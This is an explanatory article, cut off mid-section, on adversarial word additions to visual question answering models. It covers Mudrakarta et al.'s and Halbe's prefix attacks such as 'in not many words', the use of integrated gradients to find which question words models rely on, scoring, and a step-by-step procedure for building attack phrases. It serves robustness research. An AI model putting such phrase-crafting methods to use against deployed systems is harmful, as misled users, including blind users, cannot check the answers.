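# Robustness of visual question answering models to adversarial additions to the question

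## What does it mean to attack a visual question answering model by adding words?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its usual form, in which a system receives a photograph and a free-form question, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and returns an answer of a few words. The paper lists helping visually impaired people as one use, but people who cannot see the photograph cannot easily tell when the answer is wrong.

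Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, gives an example with a photograph of a fruit and the question "what is the color of this fruit?" The model answers "yellow" according to the figure's caption, though the label printed in the figure is "Banana". Adding "in not many words" to the front of the question changes the answer to "1". Halbe traces the change to the word "many", which presumably has this effect because it mostly appears in questions that ask for a count. In another of Halbe's examples, the model answers "Train" to "what is this?" but "No" to "answer this for me what is this?", and "No" can't be correct for any picture.

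Phrases like these are adversarial additions, which are words added to a question and chosen to change the model's output without changing the correct answer. Adding them before the question is a prefix attack, and adding them after it is a suffix attack.

### Two kinds of system

The older kind of VQA system is a classifier, which picks one answer from a fixed list. Kazemi and Elqursh (2017), in *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer*, describe a typical one, and it matters here because Halbe attacked it, as did the earlier study that Halbe built on, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*

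An image network turns the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 2,048 numbers describing each cell. A second network, an LSTM, processes the question word by word. It updates a running state of 1,024 numbers after each word, and only the final state goes forward. From that state and the grid the model computes two weighted averages of the cells, so that the question influences which parts of the picture count. The last layers combine the averages with the question state and assign a probability to every answer on the list. The output is the likeliest answer,

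$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a P(a \mid I, q),$$

where $I$ is the image and $q$ the question. The list holds the 3,000 most frequent answers in the training data, which cover 92% of the answers in the validation data. For one picture and the question "What color is the ball?", the top of the list was "red and white" at 0.33, "red" at 0.22 and "white and red" at 0.19.

The model combines the added words and the real question in the same running state, which it uses both to weight parts of the picture and to choose an answer. It chooses from a single list that includes colours, numbers, "yes" and "no", so nothing in the design rules out "1" as the answer to a colour question. Truncation probably doesn't explain the errors. The model cuts questions off at fifteen words, but most questions in the dataset of Agrawal and colleagues have four to ten, so adding a four-word prefix seldom causes any words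 to be cut.

Such a classifier can decline to answer only if its list of answers includes an entry for declining. Models trained on VizWiz, a dataset of photographs taken and questions spoken by blind people, have such entries. In *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built classifiers that choose among the dataset's 3,000 most frequent answers, and the two most common are "unsuitable image" and "unanswerable". The model treats these as classes like any other, so words added to the question can raise their probability too.

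Most current systems are instead vision-language models, which take images and text and generate text. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, an early open model of this kind. An image encoder produces features, and a small connector network maps them into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model then writes an answer based on the image features and the question, without a list of permitted answers. Asked about the colour of a man's shirt, a model of this design wrote "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." With the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" after the question, it wrote "Yellow."

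A vision-language model also abstains in words. It may write "Unanswerable" or a longer refusal, such as GPT-4V's reply to a trick question about a desert in a beach photograph, which began "Sorry, I cannot answer that question". The scorer must decide which sentences count as abstentions. The wording of the prompt can also change the results greatly. When Liu and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to respond with "Unanswerable" if the information was insufficient, its score on the unanswerable questions in VizWiz rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. Zhan and Derr (2025) still attach the same instruction to every VizWiz question in *Inverse-LLaVA*.

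Adding words that change a model's output is not always an attack, because developers train vision-language models to follow instructions that accompany a question. "In not many words" can reasonably shorten an answer from a sentence to a single word, but it should not change the answer from "yellow" to "1". An instruction about when to say "Unanswerable" changes what the user is asking for, so a model that abstains more often in response is following the instruction.

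### Additions and other changes to the input

Adding words is one of several ways to test a VQA model by altering its input. The table shows five of them applied to a question from Mudrakarta and colleagues, "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" The right answer is "very". The deletion and the paraphrase are made up for illustration.

| Change | Example | What happens to the right answer |
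|---|---|---|
| Addition | "in not many words how symmetrical are the white bricks …" | Stays the same |
| Substitution | "how spherical are the white bricks …" | Changes |
| Deletion | "how are the bricks" | Becomes unclear |
| Paraphrase | "how closely do the white bricks on the two sides match?" | Stays the same |
| Change to the image | The original question, with faint noise in the photograph | Stays the same |

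Paraphrasing could test whether a model copes with harmless rewording, but good paraphrases are hard to produce in bulk. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) point out that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they chose to add text instead. The systems they tested answered questions about a written passage. One passage was about the quarterback Peyton Manning and mentioned John Elway as the previous holder of an age record. The question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in an earlier Super Bowl. When Jia and Liang appended a sentence about an invented game and a quarterback called Jeff Dean, a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Because the original passage was left intact, they only had to check that the new sentence didn't contradict the right answer.

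The additions in VQA attacks are milder than that. They go into the question and are usually content-free phrases, which leave what is being asked unchanged. Halbe builds them largely from words that do not depend on context: prepositions such as "in", determiners such as "this", and qualifiers such as "many". Even these words can change a question in some positions. For example, "many" after "how" turns it into a request for a number, so the phrase as a whole has to be harmless where it is inserted.

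Jia and Liang count an altered example as valid only if a human would still judge the stated answer correct, and they checked this by having crowdworkers answer the altered examples. People scored 92.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, on the original passages, and 89.2 when one randomly chosen sentence was added. They scored 79.5 under the attack that picks the most damaging of up to five versions, but this attack also gives people up to five chances to make a mistake. Jia and Liang therefore treat the 3.4-point drop with the random sentence as the fairer figure.

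Halbe reports no such check and relies on having written the phrases by hand with the meaning in mind. That seems good enough for "in not many words", since people would be very unlikely to respond by counting the fruit. Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering*, note that people usually understand speakers who break the conventions of conversation, though with more mental effort. A longer or stranger addition would still need testing on people, because if it makes them disagree about the answer, a changed output no longer shows a fault in the model.

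### Overstability and oversensitivity

Jia and Liang also distinguished oversensitive models from overstable ones, and later work on VQA adopted the distinction. An oversensitive model changes its answer although the meaning of the input has not changed. The classic example is an image classifier that relabels a photograph after someone adds noise too faint to see. An overstable model gives the same answer although the meaning has changed.

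The fruit question shows oversensitivity, where the model changes its answer even though the question still asks for the same thing. The brick question shows overstability, where the model keeps its answer even though the meaning of the question has changed. When Mudrakarta and colleagues changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", the model of Kazemi and Elqursh still answered "very". It gave the same answer to the nonsensical question "how fast are the bricks speaking on either side of the building".

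Although the network's answers were otherwise hard to change, adding content-free prefixes, such as a polite phrase, made it fail on many questions it had answered correctly. Mudrakarta and colleagues attribute both failures to which words the network relies on. They used integrated gradients, which scores how much each input word contributes to an output, and found that generic words such as "what", "how" and "there" often had high scores, while informative nouns often had very low ones. The network therefore keeps its answer when a meaningful word with little influence is replaced, and changes it when an influential word is added, even one that means nothing in that position.

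(Terminology varies here. Mudrakarta and colleagues contrast their attacks with attacks on oversensitivity, because they have the cause in mind, namely over-reliance on a few words. Going by behaviour, as the definitions above do, an answer that changes after a content-free prefix is a case of oversensitivity.)

The distinction also matters for repairs. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022), a study of text-only language models, calls the two errors fickleness and obstinacy and treats them as a trade-off. A VQA model that learned to disregard anything in front of the question would pass every prefix test, but it would also disregard phrases that change the question, such as "ignoring the label" or "in the left half of the picture".

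### What the attacker knows

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes the attacker's knowledge among the headings of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The strongest attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each part of the input. A weaker attacker can only submit questions and see either the answer probabilities or just the answer, and the weakest has no access to the model.

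Jia and Liang's experiments give some idea of how much access to a model helps an attacker. They attacked four reading comprehension systems whose average F1 was about 76. Adding a randomly chosen distracting sentence, which requires no access, lowered the average to about 43. Trying a handful of sentences on each system and keeping the most damaging one lowered it to 31.3. A search that used the systems' output probabilities, with up to thousands of queries per example, lowered it to 6.7. That search could also use ungrammatical strings of words, which the other two attacks could not, so access may not explain the whole difference.

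Mudrakarta and colleagues used gradients to find influential words and then wrote the phrases by hand. Once a phrase is written, an attacker can use it without access to the model by putting the same few words in front of every question, whatever the picture. Halbe found influential words on one model and tried the resulting phrases on two others, so an attacker with a similar model may not need the target's gradients even to find the words. Such a phrase can also occur without an attacker, since a person might well say "Answer this for me" to a phone.

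### Scoring an answer

To say that an addition does damage, one needs a score for the answers before and after. The standard one is consensus accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from ten different people, and if $n$ of them gave the same answer as the model, the basic score is

$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right).$$

The official evaluation adds a step. It leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, computes the score against the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. The reason is comparability with human accuracy, where each person's answer can only be compared with those of the other nine. In $n$ of the ten rounds the annotator left out is one who agreed with the model, so the full score is

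$$\frac{n}{10}\min\left(\frac{n-1}{3},\, 1\right) + \frac{10-n}{10}\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right).$$

With one matching annotator, nine rounds give 1/3 and one gives 0, which averages to 0.3. With three, seven rounds give 1 and three give 2/3, which averages to 0.9. The score is 0 for no matches, 0.3 for one, 0.6 for two, 0.9 for three and 1 for four or more. Papers that quote only the basic formula sometimes give 0.67 for two matches, as the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) does.

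An answer must exactly match a reference answer after both are normalized. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the evaluation code puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips articles and most punctuation. "Yellow." matches "yellow", but "it is yellow" does not, so a vision-language model that answers in full sentences can score zero even when it is right. An addition that only makes a model's answers longer could therefore look like a very effective attack.

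Zhan and Derr reproduce a VizWiz question in which the asker has added harmless extra words: "What color is this dog? it's a yorkie." Seven annotators answered "black", two "brown" and one "unanswerable", so "black" scores 1, "brown" 0.6, "unanswerable" 0.3 and anything else 0. Zhan and Derr's model answered "Black" and scored 1, while two versions of LLaVA-1.5 answered "Unanswerable" and scored 0.3 each. If a prefix changed a model's answer from "black", the score would fall by 0.4 for "brown", by 0.7 for "unanswerable" and by the full point for any other answer, such as "1".

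The loss in accuracy therefore depends on which answer the model switches to, and it can be zero. *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a question for which "yes" earns full credit although more annotators said "no". A prefix that flipped a model from one to the other would not change its accuracy. In another example, about how some vegetables are being cut, "diced" scores 1 and "cubed" 0.6, so switching from one near-synonym to the other lowers the score by 0.4. This problem is more serious for VizWiz than for other datasets because its annotators agree less. All ten gave the same answer to only 3% of its questions, against 35% in the original VQA dataset. A study of added words should report both the drop in consensus accuracy and the share of answers that changed, since the two can differ.

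A prefix that pushes the model into abstaining also inflates its score on questions where most annotators wrote "unanswerable". Those gains can hide losses on questions the model could have answered, so later work scores the two groups of questions separately.

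## How can one find out which question words a model relies on?

The most direct way to find out whether a model relies on a word is to delete the word and run the model again. If the model's confidence in the answer "yellow" falls from 90% to 30%, the word mattered. But deletion can mismeasure the importance of words that interact. Suppose a model has two inputs and its output is their product, $F = x_1 x_2$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so deletion credits each input with 1, for a total of 2, twice the actual output. Redundant words cause the opposite error. If either of two words is enough for the answer, deleting one of them changes nothing, so neither gets any credit.

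An alternative is the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a slight change in an input. A single backward pass through the network computes it for every word. But the gradient can be zero for an input that matters a lot. For example, $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The gradient can likewise be close to zero when a classifier is nearly certain of its answer, because small changes to the question then barely change the probability.

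Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to avoid such problems. Mudrakarta et al. and Halbe both used the method to find the question words a model relies on.

### How integrated gradients works

The method starts from a baseline input, which should carry no information, and moves in a straight line to the real input, adding up gradients on the way. Let $x'$ be the baseline, $x$ the real input and $\alpha$ the fraction of the way travelled, so that the current point is $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

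$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term of this sum belongs to one input. Integrating the term for input $i$ over the whole line gives that input's attribution:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the product $x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on this line, so the share of $x_1$ is the integral of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, which is 1/2. The share of $x_2$ is also 1/2 by symmetry, and the two shares add up to the output of 1.

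For $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, the line from the baseline 0 to the input 2 passes through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its integral over $\alpha$ is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, whereas the plain gradient gave 0.

In a question, the inputs are not words but the numbers that represent them. The model turns each word into an embedding, which is a vector with many dimensions, and integrated gradients gives one value per dimension. Adding these up gives the score of the word:

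$$A_w = \sum_{d} \mathrm{IG}_{w,d}.$$

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a study of attribution methods for text classifiers, writes the same score as a dot product between the average gradient and the difference between the word's embedding and the baseline's. Positive and negative values can cancel in the sum, so a word with a score near zero may still have large effects along individual dimensions.

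Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as their baseline, made up of the embeddings that normally fill unused positions (padding), and left the image unchanged. $F$ is the probability of the model's top answer. In a hypothetical example where that probability is 0.2 with the empty question and 0.9 with the real one, the word scores would add up to 0.7. They kept the image the same because they wanted to study the words alone, and a black image in the baseline would have divided the scores between pixels and words.

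A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly for a large network, so it takes the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the product, this gives each input $(m+1)/2m$. With 20 steps, each share is 0.525, so the two add up to 1.05 instead of 1. With 300 steps, they add up to about 1.003. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the actual change in output and adding steps if the two differ.

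### What the scores guarantee

That check works because the attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Completeness follows from the derivation, which only split the total change into its terms. An input that the function does not depend on gets an attribution of zero, because its gradient is zero everywhere. Two inputs get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the baseline and the real input.

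Sundararajan and colleagues argue for their method mainly by showing that other methods lack such properties. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through the layers, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Guided back-propagation and deconvolutional networks, like the plain gradient, can give zero to an input that changed the output. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input, so it may also miss an input's effect if the network's output is flat there.

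Attention weights require no extra computation, but in a network with an LSTM they omit the influence a word has on the answer through the recurrent state. The model of Kazemi and Elqursh applies attention to parts of the image, so its weights would not show which words it relies on.

The strongest alternative to integrated gradients is the Shapley value, from game theory. It is computed by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each input makes to the output. This also gives 1/2 each for the product, but the two methods can disagree. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line, while Shapley values give 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Their stronger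 objection is the amount of computation, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and far too many orderings to try. This matters much less for questions, because ten words have only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, so exact Shapley values take about a thousand runs of the model.

Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a certain list of such properties, but this result has limits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each uniqueness proof fixes in advance what kind of method is allowed and what path it takes. The properties also concern how credit is divided, and they don't establish whether the scores predict what happens when somebody changes the question.

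### Which words led in the VQA model

Mudrakarta and colleagues applied the method to the model of Kazemi and Elqursh on VQA 1.0, a dataset of 614,163 questions. In the question about the white bricks, only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. "Symmetrical" did not, which is consistent with the model giving the same answer when "spherical" replaced it. Generic words also had the highest scores across the dataset.

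They devised an overstability test to measure how little of the question the model needs. They ranked words by how often each had the highest attribution in a question. Then they deleted all but the top-ranked words from every validation question and measured accuracy as the number of words kept grew from zero to 5,305.

With no words left, the model kept 44.3% of its original accuracy of 61.1%, so it still answered about 27% of the questions correctly. With only the word "color", it kept more than half of its original accuracy. The next words on the list were "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how", and accuracy rose almost steadily as the list grew. The authors suspect that the model uses such words to determine the type of answer, then picks one of the few answers of that type that suit the picture.

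The model reached most of its accuracy on the "color" test with an empty question, so the word adds less than the result suggests. It can only help with questions that contain it, and in those it is a strong clue to what the asker wants. The 44.3% is more striking. Mudrakarta and colleagues take it to show that the model relies largely on the image, which is plausible, but a model that ignored the image too could earn some of those points by always giving a common answer such as "yes". Testing the model with both the question and the image blanked out would distinguish between the two explanations.

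The attribution analysis leaves out all questions for which the empty question already produces the same top answer. Because of completeness, the scores divide up the change in probability between the baseline and the real question, so if the probability hardly changes, there is little to divide. If it rises from 0.4 to 0.9 without changing the answer, the scores explain why the model became more confident, but not why it chose that answer. Leaving these cases out is therefore reasonable, but it makes the sample selective. The finding that generic words rank highest comes only from questions whose wording changed the top answer, and it excludes the cases where the model ignores the question most.

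Halbe repeated the procedure on the Counter model, which has a similar structure, with questions from VQA v2. VizWiz seemed too small for judging generic words, with 20,523 training examples against 443,757 in VQA v2. Halbe computed both the total attribution of each word and its average per occurrence, which is useful because a common word can have a large total just by appearing often. The words that consistently scored high were "what", "many", "is", "this" and "how", and four of them are also among the top six of Mudrakarta and colleagues. However, Halbe considered only content-free words, so this list cannot show that such words outrank nouns.

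### How far can one trust the scores?

The choice of baseline can change the attributions. In the earlier example of the product $x_1 x_2$ with the input at $(1,1)$, the output at the baseline is 0 whether the baseline is $(0,0)$ or $(0,1)$. But starting from $(0,1)$, only $x_1$ changes along the line, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0.

A black picture is at least a valid image that shows nothing, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline and argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents an unimportant word. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) later found no discernible pattern in the integrated gradients of a question-answering model and suggests that the zero baseline may be the reason. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against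 a padding baseline because an untrained padding embedding may happen to lie close to some words and far from others. It recommends the mask token instead, which some language models learn to treat as a missing word.

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) checked how neutral these baselines are. A neutral baseline should give an output near zero. At a sequence length of 100, the model it tested gave 0.07 for a text made only of mask tokens and 1.12 for one made only of padding. The VQA model is an LSTM without a mask token, so the mask baseline isn't available for it. Its training data probably included no questions made only of padding, so it may treat one as a strange question rather than as no question.

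Some points along the line also match no real word, such as the one halfway between padding and "bricks", so the gradients there describe the model's behaviour on inputs that it never meets. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. Across three language models and three sets of film reviews, their method scored better than integrated gradients and the other methods they compared in eight of nine combinations. In one combination, removing the top fifth of the words lowered the predicted probability by 0.31 on average with the new path and by 0.25 with the straight line. The straight line is therefore somewhat less accurate, but in this example it still finds most of what the new path finds.

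Even this comparison is imperfect, because a text with a fifth of its words removed is also unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms because they could not tell whether a bad test result came from the unnatural input, the model or the attribution method.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that models behave strangely on such inputs. One of the models they tested was again that of Kazemi and Elqursh. They removed the least important word from a question, recomputed the importance of the remaining words, and repeated this until removing another word would have changed the answer. They measured importance with the gradient at the input, not with integrated gradients. VQA questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. When "What color is the flower?" was reduced to "flower?", the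 model still answered "yellow", and its confidence fell from 0.827 to 0.819.

People could not do the same. Their accuracy fell from 76.11% on the full questions to 40.60% on the reduced ones. When they saw a reduced question next to one with words deleted at random, they preferred the reduced one only 61.6% of the time.

The words that survive such a process can be nonsensical, although one would expect them to be the important ones. Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The model's confidence stays high as the meaning disappears because nobody trained it to be unsure about meaningless questions. When they trained it to be unsure about reduced questions, the average length after reduction rose from 2.30 to 2.87 words. This fits their explanation, but most of the effect remained. They also found, in reading comprehension, that removing a single unimportant word can drastically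 change the importance scores. A word's score therefore applies only to the question as it stands, and one cannot assume that several low-scoring words can be safely deleted together.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model behaves near a given input. (Linearity means, roughly, that if the inputs contribute separately to the output, each one's score depends only on its own contribution.) The theorem applies to both integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard Shapley method. The toy case above shows the problem, since the attribution at $x = 2$ is 1 even though small changes to $x$ have no effect.

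An influential variable can also get zero attribution. The function $F(x) = x(1-x)$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so with baseline 0 and input 1 the attribution is 0, even though any small change in $x$ from 1 changes the output. Mudrakarta and colleagues are therefore not quite right that influential variables always get some attribution. If a noun has a low score, the model may ignore it, or its effects may cancel along the path from baseline to input.

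The theorem concerns what the scores guarantee across all possible models, so they may still work well on a particular one. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on changed inputs, which is in effect how Mudrakarta and colleagues defend their use of the method. Prefixes they built from high-scoring words lowered the model's accuracy far more than prefixes built from low-scoring words. When they replaced the subject of a question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "tweet", the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally got right.

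Their best evidence comes from reading comprehension, where they examined 1,000 of Jia and Liang's attacks. They expected an added sentence to fail more often if it lacked a noun or adjective that had a high attribution in the question. Such sentences failed in 63% of cases, compared with 40% for the others. Attribution scores therefore helped predict which attacks would fail, even though other people had designed the attacks, but they were far from reliable for any single question. The scores seem good enough to suggest which words to try, but those words still need to be tested.

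### Attribution for current vision-language models

A vision-language model is harder to analyse than a classifier. It writes its answer as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), so one has to choose which tokens to explain. Its input includes formatting and instructions as well as the question, and one image can take up more than a thousand tokens. The baseline problem is also worse. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models that write text token by token have no trained baseline, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information.

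Researchers still use integrated gradients on these models. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, used it to study why images disturb a model's judgment of how concrete a word is. Their baseline keeps the prompt's formatting, replaces the user's text with padding and blacks out the image. They take eight steps from this baseline to the actual input, well below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest. *GrAInS* (2025) uses integrated gradients to find the most influential tokens, then uses those tokens to steer the model's internal states. Steering worked better with integrated gradients than with plain gradients, which suggests the scores are useful but doesn't directly test whether they are correct.

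Researchers now often use Shapley values to test whether a model uses the image at all. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, computed them for six models on multiple-choice questions about videos and found that the models depend heavily on the text. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, computed them for single question tokens and image regions in nine models. They measured how far a token pulls the answer towards what the model would say without the image, rather than how much it contributes to the answer. With a standard estimator, this took 1,500 runs and 23 seconds per question. They also trained a small network that predicts the values from the model's internal states in 0.13 seconds and produces almost the same overall scores (a correlation of about 0.99).

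The overall score predicts errors well on a benchmark of pictures that contradict common sense. A randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure was 64% on yes/no questions about ordinary photographs from VQA v2. The score can also guide the choice of wording. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues searched for prefixes that lower it and corrected 113 of the 374 answers that Qwen3-VL-8B had got wrong on the common-sense benchmark, while a fixed neutral prefix corrected 7. Some of that gap may come from trying many prefixes instead of one, because changing a wrong answer to a true-or-false question always corrects it. Their analysis keeps the answer instruction and the formatting fixed, so it does not score words placed there.

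Newer methods trace how information flows between tokens, including tokens in the reasoning the model writes before its answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with seven existing ones on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers removed tokens in order of attribution and measured how quickly the original response became unlikely, then restored tokens in the same order and measured how quickly its probability recovered. The new method did best on all six benchmarks. When it ranked image and text tokens together, it improved the average removal score by 18.0% and the average recovery score by 7.1%.

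Yuan and colleagues observed that when the model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, two of the older methods put no part of the image among the ten most important tokens. Option letters, punctuation and question words took up much of the list. This resembles the finding of Mudrakarta and colleagues, who blamed the model for relying on generic words, but Yuan and colleagues blame the attribution methods. They have some evidence for this, since the joint ranking became more accurate when they rescaled the scores of image and text tokens according to how much the response suffers when either kind is blanked out. However, the gain was small (from 0.602 to 0.610 on recovery, and from 0.200 to 0.187 on removal, where lower is better), so the model may well rely on some of the text tokens on that list.

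Attribution methods do worse on stricter tests. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,940 cases in which they knew which part of an X-ray the model had used. In each case, the model answered correctly, changed its answer when they edited the finding out of the marked region, and kept its answer when they edited the rest of the picture. They tested eleven common attribution methods on six models, and none found the region reliably.

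When the models answered directly, the regions picked out by integrated gradients overlapped with the true ones by only 9% to 13%, depending on the dataset. The best of the eleven on one dataset reached 39%, but it covered 99.9% of the true region with a precision of 39%, which suggests it marked nearly the whole picture. A method that blanks out anatomical regions one at a time and measures the effect on the response reached 54% on the same dataset, but only 15% on the hardest one.

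These tests cover image regions. Integrated gradients might do better on question words, which are far fewer, but there is little direct evidence on that. *Saliency-R1* (2026) and *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) also test how well their methods rank parts of the image. The latter reports smaller gains on VQA than on image captioning, and attributes this to how much of the output comes from reasoning and language habits instead of the picture.

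The closest evidence on words comes from language models without images. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a popular test favours attribution methods with high average scores because it keeps more words for them. When they made every method keep the same expected number of words, no method was consistently best at finding a small set of words that can reproduce the output.

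According to *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026), attention weights take little compute but are often unfaithful, while gradient-based methods become too slow for interactive use when a model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning. For a short question with a short answer, it is often easier to change the words and rerun the model. Deleting each word of a ten-word question in turn takes ten runs, fewer than the 20 to 300 gradient calculations of integrated gradients. Deleting each pair of words as well takes another 45 runs and reveals many of the cases in which the model relies on two words jointly or can use either one in place of the other.

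## How were those words turned into phrases that break the model?

Mudrakarta and colleagues turned their ranking of influential words into an attack on the network of Kazemi and Elqursh. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute attributions with integrated gradients for the validation questions of VQA 1.0.
2. Count how often each word has the highest attribution in a question, and rank the words by that count.
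3. Keep the generic words that can go into a phrase without changing what the question asks, such as "many" and "what".
4. Write a natural-sounding phrase from such words by hand.
5. Put the phrase in front of every validation question.
6. Run the same network again, without retraining it, and compute the new accuracy.

The attributions only narrow down the choice of words, and later researchers automated the writing of the phrase too.

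Mudrakarta and colleagues tested three phrases made this way, and three control phrases made of words that had low attributions.

| Phrase before the question | Type | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% | |
| "in not a lot of words" | Attack | 35.5% | 25.6 |
| "in not many words" | Attack | 32.5% | 28.6 |
| "what is the answer to" | Attack | 31.7% | 29.4 |
| The three attacks combined | | 19% | 42.1 |
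| "answer this" | Control | 55.7% | 5.4 |
| "tell me" | Control | 51.3% | 9.8 |
| "answer this for me" | Control | 49.8% | 11.3 |
| The three controls combined | | 46.9% | 14.2 |

Each attack phrase nearly halved the accuracy. The network scored about 27% with no question, so having the question normally adds about 34 points. Adding "What is the answer to" removed 29 of those points, even though the whole question was still there.

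The combined figure of 19% does not come from putting all three phrases in front of one question. The network answers each question three times, once with each phrase, and the question counts as correct only if it survives every phrase. With partial credit, the natural way to write this is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j s_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score on question $i$ with phrase $j$.

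The combined score can't be higher than 31.7%, the score for the most damaging phrase, and it would be exactly that if the other two phrases spoiled no further questions. If the phrases failed independently of each other, it would be about $61.1 \times 0.58 \times 0.53 \times 0.52 \approx 9.8\%$. The actual score of 19% lies between these two figures, so the phrases break partly different questions. With only one phrase in front of a question, accuracy is 32% to 36%. Readers can easily miss this because the paper's introduction gives the 19% with "in not many words" as its only example.

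### What the controls rule out

The control phrases lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on average, and the attack phrases lowered it by 27.9. The choice of words therefore matters a great deal, and an unfamiliar opening alone doesn't always make the network fail. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the attributions were crucial for writing the attack phrases.

The attack phrases also tend to be longer, however, with four to six words compared with two to four in the controls. Length seems to matter, since "answer this for me" lowers the score by 5.9 points more than "answer this". The only fair comparison on length is between "in not many words" and "answer this for me", which both have four words. The gap between them is still 17.3 points, so length probably explains some of the difference but not most of it.

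Negation is another possible explanation, because two of the attack phrases contain "not" and none of the controls do. Both concerns have a precedent in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* recounts that Naik and colleagues (2018) found that adding the same string of words to every example could change the results significantly through negation, mismatched length or overlapping words. Negation can't fully explain the results of the VQA experiment, though, because the phrase that did the most damage, "what is the answer to", contains none.

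A better control would change only one word of the phrase, for example by comparing "in not many words" with "in not long words". Several such pairs would show fairly directly whether the high-attribution words cause the errors.

The controls are also specific to one network. Two of the three contain "this", a high-attribution word in the model Halbe analysed, and Halbe used "answer this for me" as an attack.

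### The answer-type explanation

Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that generic words determine the type of answer. If so, "many" in a prefix can lead the network to treat a colour question as a counting question and answer with the number that best fits the picture.

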